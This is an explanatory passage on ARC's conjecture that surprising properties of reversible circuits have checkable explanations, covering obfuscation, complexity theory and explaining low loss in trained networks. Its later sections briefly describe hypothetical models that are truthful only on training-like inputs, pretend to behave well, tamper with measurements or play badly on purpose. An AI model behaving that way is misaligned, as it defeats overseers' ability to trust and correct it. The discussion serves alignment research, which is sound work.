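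De Bona also considered the stronger assumption that the original V₀ rejects at least a fraction δ of the new circuits at every step. Each step would then add only one run of V₀, so 44 steps would take 45 runs. Neyman pointed out that this might prove too much. For n = 16 and δ = 0.1, about 610,000 steps would bring the error rate below 10^−27,907, leaving no mistakes. The number of steps needed grows only polynomially with n, so the final verifier would be efficient and perfect, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

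De Bona replied that this also requires the functions f not to become slower as the steps continue, and conceded that this is quite optimistic. Neyman thinks there is unlikely to be a fairly easy proof that the conjecture is equivalent to NP = coNP.

De Bona thinks amplification should make people somewhat less confident in the conjecture, since a stronger claim is less likely to be true. Hilton disagrees. He finds the amplified version plausible if the resources required are allowed to grow exponentially in 1/ε, so even a proof of amplification without extra assumptions wouldn't significantly change his view.

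### What would a refutation require?

If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true, because V can then check perfect certificates of P, and only a tiny share of large random circuits have P. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and also that the complexity class P is not equal to NP. Both questions have been open for decades, so anyone trying to refute the conjecture will probably have to rely on an unproved assumption, such as one from cryptography.

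A refutation also has to show that every efficient verifier either accepts too many random circuits or misses circuits with P at infinitely many sizes. Finding a circuit that defeats one particular verifier isn't enough, because V can contain a finite list of exceptions and π can be as long as any fixed power of the circuit's size.

One reader of ARC's post argued that nobody could prove that a particular family of circuits was a counterexample. Such a proof would have to show that every circuit in the family has P, so it could serve as π, with small changes for each circuit. V can include an ordinary proof checker and accept any circuit for which π is a valid proof of P. If the proof system is sound, this never makes V accept a circuit that lacks P. Circuits with short proofs of P therefore can't refute the conjecture.

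Neyman replied that this rules out only constructive refutations. One might still prove that for every V there is some circuit with P that V misses, without identifying the circuit, for example by showing that a large collection must contain such a circuit.

### Could the conjecture be true but unprovable?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that if its conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, meaning that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove it. A proof would have to rule out that some circuit has P purely by chance. ARC expects that no proof can do this, even though such a coincidence is extremely unlikely. Similarly, a counterexample to Dyson's statement about reversed powers of 2 is extremely unlikely, but nobody knows how to rule one out.

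Suppose someone proposes a specific V, a specific limit on the length of π, and a size above which both conditions should hold. If V fails at some larger size, trying every circuit of that size with every permitted π would reveal the failure. This computation is enormous but finite, so ZFC could prove that V fails. Therefore, if ZFC can't disprove the claim that this V works, the claim is true.

ARC therefore thinks it is realistic to look for a specific V that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does.

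### What do researchers believe?

Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, though he doesn't give their reasons or say how many he asked. He did his doctorate in Columbia University's theory group and has discussed the conjecture with a few professors in the field. De Bona and Aaronson also lean toward thinking it is false.

ARC believes the conjecture mainly because of the intuition behind Gowers's principle, not because of complexity theory. It also has a little experimental evidence. Neyman says that ARC randomly sampled small reversible circuits that have P, and that in each case the reason for P was obvious from looking at the circuit. He acknowledges that this may not hold for larger circuits. The experiments also provide little evidence about exceptional circuits, which random sampling would rarely find.

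No proof or refutation has appeared since ARC published the conjecture, and ARC had already stopped working on it directly some time before then.

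## Obfuscated circuits: can cryptography produce structure without an explanation?

Cryptography can hide how a program works, so it is a natural place to look for a counterexample to ARC's conjecture. One could take a circuit that has P for a simple reason and rewrite it so that no efficient algorithm can find the reason. The rewritten circuit still has P, but it isn't obvious that any explanation would make V accept it.

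### A circuit with a hidden reason

Rewriting a circuit doesn't change its outputs, so it can't hide every reason a circuit might have P. If a circuit has P because one wire always comes out flipped, anyone who runs it a few times will notice. A counterexample must be a circuit that has P even though its outputs look random.

We can build such a circuit using gates that keep the last n bits at zero whenever they start at zero. Any gate on the first 2n wires does this. So does a Toffoli gate with one of its two control bits on the last n wires, because it does nothing when that bit is 0. Let A and B be long random circuits of these gates, and let C₀ apply A, then a NOT gate on the last wire, then B.

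If the input ends in n zeros, the string still ends in n zeros after A. The NOT gate then changes the last bit to 1. B permutes the strings that end in n zeros among themselves, so it can't turn any other string into one of them. C₀ therefore has P, whatever A and B are.

Running C₀ is unlikely to reveal this, because A and B should scramble nearly all strings thoroughly. Inputs that end in n zeros never give outputs that do, but a random permutation would produce such an output only once in 2ⁿ attempts, so for n = 100 nobody could notice the difference. Anyone who reads the circuit, however, will see that every gate except one preserves an ending of n zeros, so an obfuscator has to hide this.

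### What indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees

An obfuscator O is an efficient program that takes a circuit C and some random bits r and outputs a circuit O(C, r) that computes the same function. Ideally, the new circuit would reveal nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. In 2001, cryptographers proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a weaker goal. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, "x AND (y OR z)" and "(x AND y) OR (x AND z)" compute the same function. If we add a useless gate to the first so that both have three gates, their obfuscated versions shouldn't reveal which formula we started with.

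iO doesn't by itself require any problem to be hard. If P equaled NP, an obfuscator could replace each circuit with the alphabetically first of its smallest equivalents, which would erase every difference between equivalent circuits. But if P and NP differ, iO makes public-key encryption and much of the rest of modern cryptography possible, as Canetti and colleagues explain.

The first general candidates for iO appeared in 2013, and attacks broke many of the schemes that followed. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai later published the first schemes with a security proof based on relatively well-understood assumptions. Canetti and colleagues still call general obfuscation purely theoretical, because the obfuscated programs are far too large and slow. According to the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe iO exists.

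If they are right, no efficient procedure can take an arbitrary circuit and recover the structure its designer started with. But circuits from the known obfuscation schemes still have a distinctive layout that a random circuit would almost never have, so V could accept every circuit with that layout and still reject 99% of random circuits. To threaten the conjecture, an obfuscator would have to produce circuits that look like random reversible circuits.

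### The seed as an explanation

Suppose such an obfuscator exists and turns C₀ into a circuit C that looks random. The advice π can contain C₀, the random bits r that the obfuscator used, and the position of the NOT gate. V reruns the obfuscator on C₀ with r and checks that the result is C. It then checks that every gate in C₀ except the NOT gate preserves an ending of n zeros. If the obfuscator provably preserves each circuit's function, these checks prove that C has P.

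The same argument works for any efficient generator that turns a random seed into a circuit with P. The advice consists of the generator's code, the seed and a proof that every output of the generator has P. V checks the proof and runs the generator on the seed. Such a generator therefore can't refute the conjecture by itself, however well it obfuscates its circuits.

V needs enough time to run the generator. If V is limited to n⁵ steps and the generator takes n¹⁰, V can't repeat the construction. We can choose a V with a higher time limit for any particular generator, but no single V runs long enough for every polynomial-time generator.

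ARC applies the same idea to AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, can reproduce the network. But running that program means repeating the training, so ARC speculates that the advice might be a series of programs, starting with a short, slow one and moving to longer, faster ones.

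### Compression as evidence

A short seed is a compressed description of the circuit, and compression alone could satisfy one of V's two conditions. Suppose all circuits of a given size are equally likely and each takes L bits to describe. Let V accept a circuit if π is a program of at most L − 10 bits that prints the circuit within a set time. There are fewer than 2^(L−9) such programs, so V accepts fewer than one in 512 random circuits, or about 0.2%.

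This V rejects more than 99% of random circuits without checking whether they have P. It would also satisfy the other condition if every circuit with P had a short program that quickly printed the circuit.

Every large enough circuit with P has a short program if we ignore the running time. The program lists all circuits of that size, tests each one for P, and prints the k-th circuit that passes. Pairwise independence suggests that at most about one large circuit in 2ⁿ⁻¹ has P, so k takes about n − 1 fewer bits than the circuit. For large n, this difference exceeds the length of the rest of the program.

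The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. ARC describes it as a simple exercise to show that any strange property of a network lowers this complexity. But the program above is useless to V because it tests an exponential number of inputs on an enormous number of circuits. It is not known whether a fast program always exists too. ARC suspects that some complexity measure that accounts for running time is relevant when its estimates fail, but it doesn't have a precise claim.

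### Generators that only probably work

A random procedure may produce circuits that almost certainly have P, even though no one can prove that a particular one does. Let g be a pseudorandom generator that turns n bits into 2n bits. Choose a random 2n-bit string y and build an ordinary circuit that takes x as input and outputs 1 exactly when g(x) = y. There are 2²ⁿ possible values of y, and g can output at most 2ⁿ of them, so this circuit almost certainly never outputs 1. ARC's coNP-hardness construction then turns it into a reversible circuit that has P exactly when y is not an output of g, and we can obfuscate the result.

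The seed now consists of y and the obfuscator's random bits. If g is a proof complexity generator that is hard for every proof system, there is no short proof that y is outside its range, so the seed can't be extended to a proof of P. V can't detect the unlucky cases by itself either, because no efficient program can distinguish the outputs of g from random strings.

V can still accept all circuits of this kind. A few of them lack P, but the construction almost never arises by chance, so these mistakes are within V's allowed error. The seed is a good heuristic argument for P, though not a proof.

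However, V must handle every construction of this kind. We could program V to recognize this one, but others might work for reasons nobody has thought of, each with its own heuristic argument. If the seed is shorter than the circuit and the generator is fast enough, V can accept because the seed compresses the circuit. If the seed is longer, V needs a general way to decide whether the generator is likely to produce circuits with P. Nobody has shown that one program can do this, so the seed argument defeats many proposed counterexamples but does not prove the conjecture.

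### An explanation nobody can find

The conjecture requires only that π exists. If an obfuscator can make circuits with P look random, no efficient program can find π for all of them.

To see why, suppose a program F did find an acceptable π for each obfuscated circuit. Running F on a circuit and giving the result to V would then be an efficient test that accepted every obfuscated circuit and rejected 99% of random ones, so the obfuscated circuits wouldn't look random. The person who obfuscated the circuit still has π, because they know the original circuit and the random bits.

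Cliques in graphs are a simpler example, which also appears in Westover's informal notes on the conjecture. A clique is a set of vertices all joined to each other. In a random graph with a million vertices, where each edge is present with probability 1/2, the largest clique should have fewer than 40 vertices. The expected number of cliques with 200 vertices is about 10^−5,165. But we can plant one by choosing 200 vertices and adding all the missing edges between them. The list of those vertices explains the coincidence, and anyone can check it. In a graph of this size, the known efficient algorithms find a planted clique only if it has at least around 1,000 vertices, so they wouldn't find this one.

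Public-key encryption can rely on a short explanation that exists but is hard to find. Canetti, Luo and Zhang (2026), in *How to Encrypt with Random Reversible Circuits*, study schemes in which the public key is an obfuscated cipher that anyone can run to encrypt a message. The cipher's secret key is a short explanation of the circuit's behavior, but the scheme is secure only if outsiders can't extract that key from the circuit.

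For the same reason, ARC says that analyzing a finished network would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated its weights. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the network's training.

### Circuits without a designer

In all these examples, somebody put the structure there and knows what it is. One reader of ARC's post asked about a harder case, a circuit chosen uniformly at random from all reversible circuits of depth n that have P. Such a circuit has no designer or seed, so it is unclear why it should have a short explanation.

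Neyman answered by citing ARC's experiments with small circuits sampled this way, in which every circuit satisfied P for an obvious reason. ARC has not published the data, so nobody else can check how large the circuits were, how many it examined or what counted as obvious.

We can estimate what such an experiment should find. One obvious reason for P is that a bit on one of the last n wires passes through the circuit without interference, perhaps moving between wires, and arrives flipped on one of the last n wires. A random gate passes a given bit on to one of its three outputs, either unchanged or flipped, with probability 3/35. For a circuit with D layers, the probability of this kind of structure is therefore roughly

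n × 1/3 × 1/2 × (3/35)^D.

The factor n is the number of starting wires, 1/3 is the approximate chance that the bit ends up among the last n wires, and 1/2 is the chance that it arrives flipped.

| n | Layers | Estimated chance of a passing bit that flips | Estimated chance of P without structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 16 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 49 | 10⁻⁵² | 10⁻⁵⁶ |

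With n = 4 and four layers, a circuit with P is about a thousand times more likely to have this obvious structure than to have P by chance. This fits what Neyman reports. With 16 layers, as in ARC's proposed distribution, nearly all circuits with P should have it by chance, and examining their gates shouldn't turn up a reason. That doesn't contradict the conjecture, which allows exceptions for small n.

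With n² layers, the obvious structure becomes a more common reason for P than chance only from about n = 7. At that size, P is too rare for anyone to find an example by testing random circuits. The circuits that ARC could sample this way therefore provide little evidence about the deep ones in its conjecture.

For large n, the theoretical bounds on P are better evidence. They suggest that P isn't much more common than its simplest causes, so a large circuit chosen uniformly at random from those with P may well have an obvious reason for having P. But V must also handle the exceptional circuits that such a sample would miss.

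### Obfuscation by local mixing

Ran Canetti, Claudio Chamon, Eduardo Mucciolo and Andrei Ruckenstein propose an obfuscator designed specifically for reversible circuits. It makes many small random changes to a circuit, each of which preserves the circuit's function. Although each change is easy to undo, the researchers hope that together the changes will destroy every trace of the original structure.

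For example, a circuit might replace b with b XOR a, and then c with c XOR b. The second step uses the updated b, so the final value of c is a XOR b XOR c in terms of the original values. We get the same result by first replacing c with c XOR b, then c with c XOR a, and finally b with b XOR a. This version has three gates instead of two, and the original two appear in the opposite order.

Some changes provide very little protection. Most pairs of gates act on different wires, so the obfuscator can swap them without changing what the circuit computes, but an attacker can undo the swaps by sorting the gates into a standard order. If the obfuscator replaces pairs of gates with larger groups, the attacker can look for the resulting clusters.

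The proposed method therefore has two stages. The first repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with slightly larger equivalents, which adds redundancy to the circuit. The second replaces larger groups with different groups of the same size, so that the redundancy spreads across the circuit and becomes hard to locate. Canetti and colleagues emphasize that their security analysis is far from rigorous.

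A group of programmers implemented a version of local mixing and offered $10,000 to anyone who could undo it. The original circuit had 64 wires and 1,014 gates, and the obfuscated version had 12,111 gates. *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* is a first-hand account of cracking it. The implementation appears to have used only moves that replaced two to four gates with four. Canetti and colleagues had warned that enlarging small groups of gates isn't enough, so the attack doesn't show that local mixing would fail with both of its stages.

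A seed could be longer than the description of the circuit itself. In the test, the obfuscator made more than 200,000 moves, and recording only where each one took place would take about 2 million bits. The final circuit takes about 260,000 bits to describe. If the program derived its choices from a short random seed, that seed would be a much shorter explanation. If it drew new random bits for every choice, a full record would exceed the nearly linear length that ARC suspects is enough for π, but it would still satisfy the conjecture's polynomial limit.

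### From random circuits to all circuits

Canetti and colleagues use local mixing directly only on random circuits of limited length. One of their security requirements is that two obfuscated versions of the same random circuit shouldn't look more alike than obfuscated versions of two different random circuits with the same function. They then use these pieces to obfuscate any circuit:

1. Take a random circuit and obfuscate it twice. Run one version forwards and the other backwards. The combined circuit leaves every input unchanged, so it computes the identity.
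2. Generate identity circuits until one begins with the gate that needs to be hidden. Remove that gate. The remaining circuit must undo it, and since each gate in their construction is its own inverse, the remaining circuit does the same thing as the gate.
3. Do this for every gate in the original circuit and join the results. At each join, obfuscate the gates on both sides together to hide the boundary.

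With 64 wires, there are about 2 million different gates, so the second step might require about that many attempts for each gate.

The proof that this is secure needs a new assumption about random circuits with a known function. Let C be any circuit, split into a first part C₁ and a second part C₂, and let R be a random circuit. Consider two ways to produce a long circuit with the same function as C:

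- Choose one at random from all circuits of the required length that compute this function.
- Choose a random circuit that does the same as C₁ followed by R. Join it to a random circuit that does the same as R run backwards followed by C₂.

The assumption is that no efficient observer can tell which method produced the circuit. In the second method, R hides the original intermediate result at the point where the two halves meet. If the assumption is true, even someone who knows what a long random circuit computes can't learn how its individual parts contribute.

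Canetti and colleagues warn in their preprint that this assumption might be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false. Nobody knows an efficient way to sample these circuits, or even to recognize in general that a circuit computes the identity.

*Circuit complexity and functionality* (2023) compares the method to opening the constriction between two containers of gas, which lets the gas spread until the containers reach equilibrium. The proposed moves let gates and complexity flow between parts of a circuit in the same way. In equilibrium, every circuit with the same size and function is equally likely, so a random one reveals only its size and function.

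### Does a short chain of moves always exist?

If a short chain of moves leads from C₀ to C, that chain is an explanation. V can check each move and then verify that C₀ has P. This works even if nobody used those moves to make C, so such a chain could explain a circuit that had no designer.

Circuits that compute the identity are a good test case, and ARC includes them among its examples of surprising behavior that should have a structural reason. A random permutation on ten wires has a one in 1,024! chance of being the identity, or about 10^−2,640. A circuit followed by its own reverse has an obvious reason to be the identity, but local moves could disguise that reason. The question is whether every identity circuit can be reduced to the empty circuit by a short chain of such moves.

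*Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, by Stephen Jordan, notes that a finite set of local rules is enough to connect any two equivalent circuits of Toffoli gates. But the chain of rewrites connecting them almost certainly doesn't always have polynomial length. If it did, it would be a short certificate of equivalence, and NP would equal coNP.

Jordan proves that recognizing identity circuits is hard by encoding a formula f in a circuit. The circuit performs four steps on five wires:

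1. Swap two neighboring wires.
2. Move all five values one place around a cycle if f is true.
3. Swap the same two wires again.
4. Undo the second step if f is true.

The two swaps cancel if f is false, but if f is true they act on different values and leave the wires in a different order. An extra wire makes the construction work for every starting value. The circuit is therefore the identity exactly when no setting makes f true, and a short chain reducing the circuit to nothing would prove that no such setting exists.

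A similar argument limits obfuscation. Suppose a perfect obfuscator gave exactly the same distribution of outputs for any two equivalent circuits of the same size. Some choice of random bits would then make the two outputs identical, and those bits would certify that the circuits were equivalent. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that perfect iO would therefore imply NP = coNP. Ordinary iO avoids this because it only requires that efficient observers can't tell the outputs apart.

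*Circuit complexity and functionality* suggests that equivalent circuits may fall into separate sectors, according to Canetti and colleagues' summary. Local moves would mix the circuits within each sector in polynomial time without reaching other sectors. Local mixing could still be secure if efficient observers couldn't distinguish circuits from different sectors.

A circuit without a short chain can still have an explanation in ARC's sense. V can check for Jordan's distinctive construction and accept it without deciding whether f can be true. The identity is also easy to test by sampling, because a random permutation almost never maps a random input to itself. Violations of P, by contrast, can be too rare to find this way, so obfuscated identity circuits are a useful illustration but not a counterexample to the conjecture.

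### Westover's attempts at refutation

Westover tried to refute more general versions of the principle, one about random circuits and another about random formulas. In the version about formulas, an efficient program generates formulas that are very rarely unsatisfiable. Under the proposed principle, some verifier should accept every unsatisfiable formula when given suitable advice, but reject most of the generated formulas.

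This looked vulnerable because, for most random unsatisfiable formulas, every refutation of a standard kind is exponentially long. Westover noted that other kinds of proof might be shorter.

Jacob Hilton objected that the setup assumed the true probability of the surprising property was tiny, whereas ARC requires only a heuristic estimate to be tiny. As with the triangle counts, if the true probability were small enough to rule out every example, there would be nothing to explain.

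Westover accepted this and marked the attempts as not counting. He then turned to the reversible-circuit version but found it annoying to work with, and his notes contain no refutation of it. He expects the principle to hold for many systems that are roughly compressible, but not in general.

### Does certifiable hardness need special structure?

Hard problems may have short certificates only when they have a special mathematical structure. Research on NP ∩ coNP, the class of questions for which both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates, tests a related idea. For example, this class includes the question of whether a particular bit in the list of a number's prime factors is 1. The answer is easy to check with the factors but may be very hard to find without them.

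Most known candidates for hard problems in this class rely on number theory, and quantum computers could solve most of them efficiently. By contrast, any good cryptographic hash function seems to provide hard problems in NP. This raises the question of whether a hard problem needs more structure when both its yes and no answers have certificates.

*Hard Languages in NP ∩ coNP and NIZK Proofs from Unstructured Hardness* (Ghosal, Ishai and colleagues, 2023) gives the first evidence that hard languages in NP ∩ coNP can exist without algebraic structure. The paper starts with an injective one-way function f, which is easy to compute, hard to invert and never maps two different inputs to the same output. A random function with outputs three times as long as its inputs almost always has these properties, so f doesn't require any algebra.

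Given y = f(x), the problem is to decide whether the first bit of x is 1. The string x certifies either answer, but it is hard to find from y. If y isn't an output of f, there is no x and neither answer has a certificate. Ghosal and colleagues solve this by attaching a zero-knowledge proof that y is an output of f, which shows that x exists without revealing anything else about it. If the proof is invalid, the answer is "no", which anyone can check. If it is valid, x certifies the answer.

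The result assumes that all programs can consult a shared random function, called a random oracle, and that injective one-way functions or something slightly weaker exist. Replacing the oracle with a hash function gives a concrete candidate, but nobody has proved that it works. Earlier research had shown that a broad class of constructions couldn't succeed using only injective one-way functions and iO. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this barrier by using the function's code and allowing a small chance of error.

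This weakens the suspicion that certificates need algebraic structure, but it is only indirect evidence for ARC's conjecture. The certificates exist because the construction includes them, just as an obfuscated circuit has a seed because somebody chose one. A circuit that has P but that nobody designed might have nothing comparable.

V could also accept a circuit without receiving an explanation in the ordinary sense if π contained a zero-knowledge proof that some seed produces the circuit, instead of the seed itself. The proof would give good grounds for accepting that the circuit has P, but it would reveal nothing about the structure that causes P.

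## Low loss in a trained network: what would have to be explained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies surprising properties of circuits because it wants to explain why trained networks have surprisingly low loss. Loss measures how badly a network predicts its data. ARC gives the example of GPT-4, whose loss on its training data is far lower than a random network's.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. An average loss of 3 means that the network typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 1/20.

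We can use the counting rule to check whether this is an outrageous coincidence. The probabilities that a network gives to all texts of a certain length add up to 1, so at most one text in 2^S can receive 2^S times its even share. Lowering the loss from 10.8 to 3 multiplies the probability of the text by about 2^11.3 per token, or 2^(226 billion) over 20 billion tokens. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can take only 2^(16 billion) forms, so if the text had nothing to do with the network, we shouldn't expect any of them to predict it this well.

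For a text of 100 million tokens, the same loss corresponds to a factor of only about 2^(1.1 billion), so the counting rule no longer rules out chance. A network of this size could also store the whole text.

### A complete explanation that people may not understand

Part of the gap between 10.8 and 3 is easy to explain, because a network can beat uniform guessing just by learning how common each token is, but ARC wants to explain the whole gap. Its methods may resemble those of interpretability researchers, who often look for parts of a network that correspond to recognizable concepts. But ARC says it can't rely on convenient assumptions, such as that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal values.

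An incomplete explanation could leave out the part that matters for safety. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano gives the example of a model that answers truthfully only when its input looks like training data. Its loss would be low, and an explanation of how it finds the truth would seem adequate, but only a complete explanation would include the mechanism that makes it truthful in training and not elsewhere.

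The Alignment Research Center doesn't think it is safe to assume that people will be able to understand such mechanisms. According to its *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, because a program would use it rather than a person.

Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be right, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. For example, anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves simple random math problems, but nobody can work out that rate by analyzing the model. He thinks the only difference between large networks and the systems that mathematicians and physicists have explained is that the networks are much more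 complex.

The conjecture about reversible circuits tests the first bet. For that reason, the Alignment Research Center says it might change direction if the conjecture proved false, unless the failure came from a flaw in the statement unrelated to explanations.

### A conjecture about transformers

Even a proof of the circuit conjecture wouldn't directly show that low loss has an explanation. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post therefore suggested that ARC look for a conjecture that implies the result it wants, and sketched one about transformers.

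The sketch starts with a computable process that generates random text with significantly lower entropy than uniformly random text. The surprising property is that a transformer T has low average loss when predicting this text. The conjecture is that there is a deterministic polynomial-time verifier V that reads T and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

- If T has low average loss, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
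- For 99% of transformers, no π makes V accept.

The entropy of the process is the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve. Suppose the process chooses one of 50,000 tokens uniformly at random, writes it twice, and repeats. No predictor can do better on the first copy than guessing evenly, which gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A good predictor will always get the second copy right, so the lowest possible average loss is half of that, about 5.4. If every token were chosen uniformly at random, no network could do better than even guessing, and there would be no low loss to explain.

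The sketch doesn't specify how to choose a random transformer. If the weights are random, as they are before training, low loss will be extremely rare. But if we train transformers on the process from different random starting points, most may have low loss. In that case, V can't accept all the low-loss transformers and still reject 99% of the transformers chosen this way.

Anyone who can run the process can estimate the average loss by sampling. If the loss varies by about 1 from text to text, 10,000 texts are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.01. But the commenter points out that V can't just test T on a few inputs. V is deterministic and has to accept every transformer with low average loss, including one that does badly on exactly the texts V tests.

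But the advice can specify the text. If T has an average loss of at most 6, its loss is at most 6 on at least one text. Let π be such a text. V runs T on π and accepts if the loss is at most 6, so V meets the first condition.

V may meet the second condition as well. Networks usually start training with small weights, which tend to spread the probability fairly evenly over the vocabulary. If a random transformer never gives any token more than ten times the uniform probability, its loss on every text is at least ln 5,000, or about 8.5, so no π can make V accept. The conjecture would be true, but the "explanation" would be a single text that the network predicts well.

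Larger random weights might prevent this trick. For example, a random transformer might always predict the same token with high probability, and π could then be that token repeated many times. V would then have to check that the text was typical of the process. But V would still only be sampling, and π wouldn't have to describe how the network works.

The sketch has this problem because examples can provide evidence of low average loss, but not of property P. ARC has since turned to a different kind of claim, which requires an estimator to predict a network's average behavior as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of compute.

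As with AlphaZero, the advice could also be a recipe for repeating the training, consisting here of the data and the random seed. For the artificial process in the sketch, π could be short, because a seed can generate the data too. Such a recipe would explain where the weights came from, but not how they produce good predictions.

Real-world text has no such seed. In the earlier example, the 20 billion tokens take about 312 billion bits, almost twenty times as many as the network's weights. The conjecture's polynomial limit allows this length, but the evidence would be weak, because with so much more data than weights, counting can't rule out that almost any weights could result from training on some choice of data.

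### How trained networks differ from random circuits

| | Reversible circuit with P | Trained network with low loss |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Any circuit with P counts | An optimizer adjusted the weights to reduce the loss |
| Property | Certain inputs never give certain outputs | The average error is small |
| Exceptions | None | Allowed if they are rare or mild |
| Depends on | The circuit alone | The network and its data |
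| Simple sampling | Usually can't detect a violation | Can estimate the loss |

An optimizer's choice of weights is neither random nor the worst possible. It may create mechanisms that need explaining, but it can also select weights that do well by chance. Suppose each of a million random networks answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions, with an even chance of getting each one right. A typical network will answer about 5,000 correctly, and the best will answer about 5,240. If we keep only the best one, its score will look surprising, but nothing in its weights will explain it, and it will be right about half the time on new questions.

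The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a similar case where a training algorithm tries many random sets of weights until it finds an unlucky one. An algorithm that monitors training can detect this and report it as part of the explanation, but it can't give a short proof. ARC is willing to let its estimator rely on such reports. This differs significantly from the circuit conjecture, where V must reject 99% of random circuits no matter what π contains.

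ARC also argues that an explanation about as long as the list of weights should be enough, because it would be an outrageous coincidence if an object contained much more structure than its own description, without repetition.

The dependence on data is harder to deal with. ARC suggests combining the network with a generative model, which turns random numbers into realistic inputs. To study a classifier of animal pictures, for example, one could analyze a larger network that generates a picture and then classifies it. The larger network's behavior would depend only on its weights and random numbers. But the generative model was itself trained on real pictures, so any explanation of why its pictures look like animals would have the same problem.

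### "Barack" followed by "Obama"

Suppose a language model gives "Obama" a probability of 95% after "Barack". In principle, we could explain this prediction by tracing the calculation through the weights. The loss is 0.05 if the next word is "Obama", but 11.5 if it is a word the model gave a probability of one in 100,000. To explain why the average loss is low, we therefore also need to know that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the text.

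This is an empirical regularity in the data, which one has to observe and can't deduce from the network's weights. Its causes include an election and the events that led up to it, all of which are outside the network.

A reader asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC) whether it would count as an explanation to say that a network had learned a compressed lookup table of its data and interpolated between the entries. ARC's best guess was that an explanation would model the network's internal values and, like the network, include facts such as "Obama" following "Barack". ARC added that its picture was incomplete.

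The reader worried that such an explanation might consist almost entirely of special cases. Predicting text well takes a vast amount of knowledge, and many tokens require little else. Grammar and vocabulary also account for much of the improvement. An explanation of low loss could therefore be mostly a list of facts and rules of thumb, and might not show whether these could combine dangerously.

In the example with 20 billion tokens, the network's 16 billion bits of weights reduce the total surprise by about 226 billion bits, or 14 bits per bit of weights. The network therefore can't be storing the text word for word. It could still be a large store of special cases if most of them apply many times, as the one about "Barack" does.

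Such a store would not contradict the claim that low loss has an explanation, because ARC allows an explanation to be as long as the network itself. The objection is more serious for ARC's practical aims, because an explanation that accounts for nearly all of the loss might reveal very little about a mechanism that hardly affects the loss but matters a great deal for safety.

### Where should explanation stop?

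David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become skeptical of its plans. In 2025 he argued that ARC's hope of explaining every phenomenon in a network can't be right as stated, because some phenomena, such as "Obama" following "Barack", have no explanation within the network.

Once we allow such exceptions, we have to decide where they end. Suppose a model behaves well in every test. If we accept this as another regularity in the data, we still can't tell whether the model is only pretending. Matolcsi sees no clear line between harmless regularities and patterns complicated enough to hide deception.

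At the time, ARC didn't plan to draw such a line. It hoped to define a score for explanations and have an automated search improve that score with a fixed amount of compute, starting with whatever was important and easy to explain. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define the score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. A score that rewarded deeper explanations might lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used. The search could use up its compute this way before reaching the parts that matter for safety.

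One response would be to explain only as much as the model has learned. Matolcsi found it unclear what this means when a model uses a search engine or a Python interpreter, or talks to people. Its success then depends on things outside it, so an explanation based only on what it has learned might show why it predicts success but not why it succeeds.

He also pointed out that we often explain events by citing someone's goals. We expect food on a shop's shelves because its employees are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. But if we explain an AI system's good results by saying that it is competent and aims to produce them, we can't tell whether it gets them honestly or by tampering with the measurements.

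### Christiano's reply

In 2026 Christiano replied that ARC had changed its mind about what it may take as given. It had expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, as regularities. He agreed that this was worrying, because one could just as easily treat a model's truthfulness as a brute fact.

ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only when the data come from an unknown source. It no longer takes the value of a queen as given when two programs play chess, because the rules and the programs determine how often each one wins. Christiano says it should therefore be possible to derive, for instance, that losing its queen makes a model 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing a number of test games.

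Christiano expects that people could also use such an explanation to answer other questions about the chess program. If the program played badly on purpose in certain positions, the estimated chance of winning should fall there, even if nobody had defined "trying to win", because the explanation would have to include whatever normally makes the program play well.

For data from the world, he wants the facts taken as given to be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and the network stores it in a tiny share of its parameters. The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, since stating it requires describing the model. It could be a basic fact about the data only if the process that produced the data discarded every case in which this particular model misbehaved, and no sensible learning method would adopt that hypothesis.

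Some data, such as pairs (x, f(x)) for a randomly chosen function f, have no simpler description than the data themselves. But Christiano argues that a model can be dangerous only if it does interesting internal computation, such as planning, and that ARC should be able to explain this computation.

He also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which parts of a model deserve explanation. One explanation, about as long as the weights, should cover all the structure the model has learned, while direct computation handles the unstructured details. The explanation could then include the facts about apples and the Moon separately, as the model does.

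### What the reply leaves open

Christiano's reply is clear about chess but less complete about language. He accepts that separating learning about the data from analyzing the computation takes real work, and that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) isn't concentrating on this yet. ARC lists this separation as one of the things its plan still needs, because often the only description of a real-world distribution is a large number of examples.

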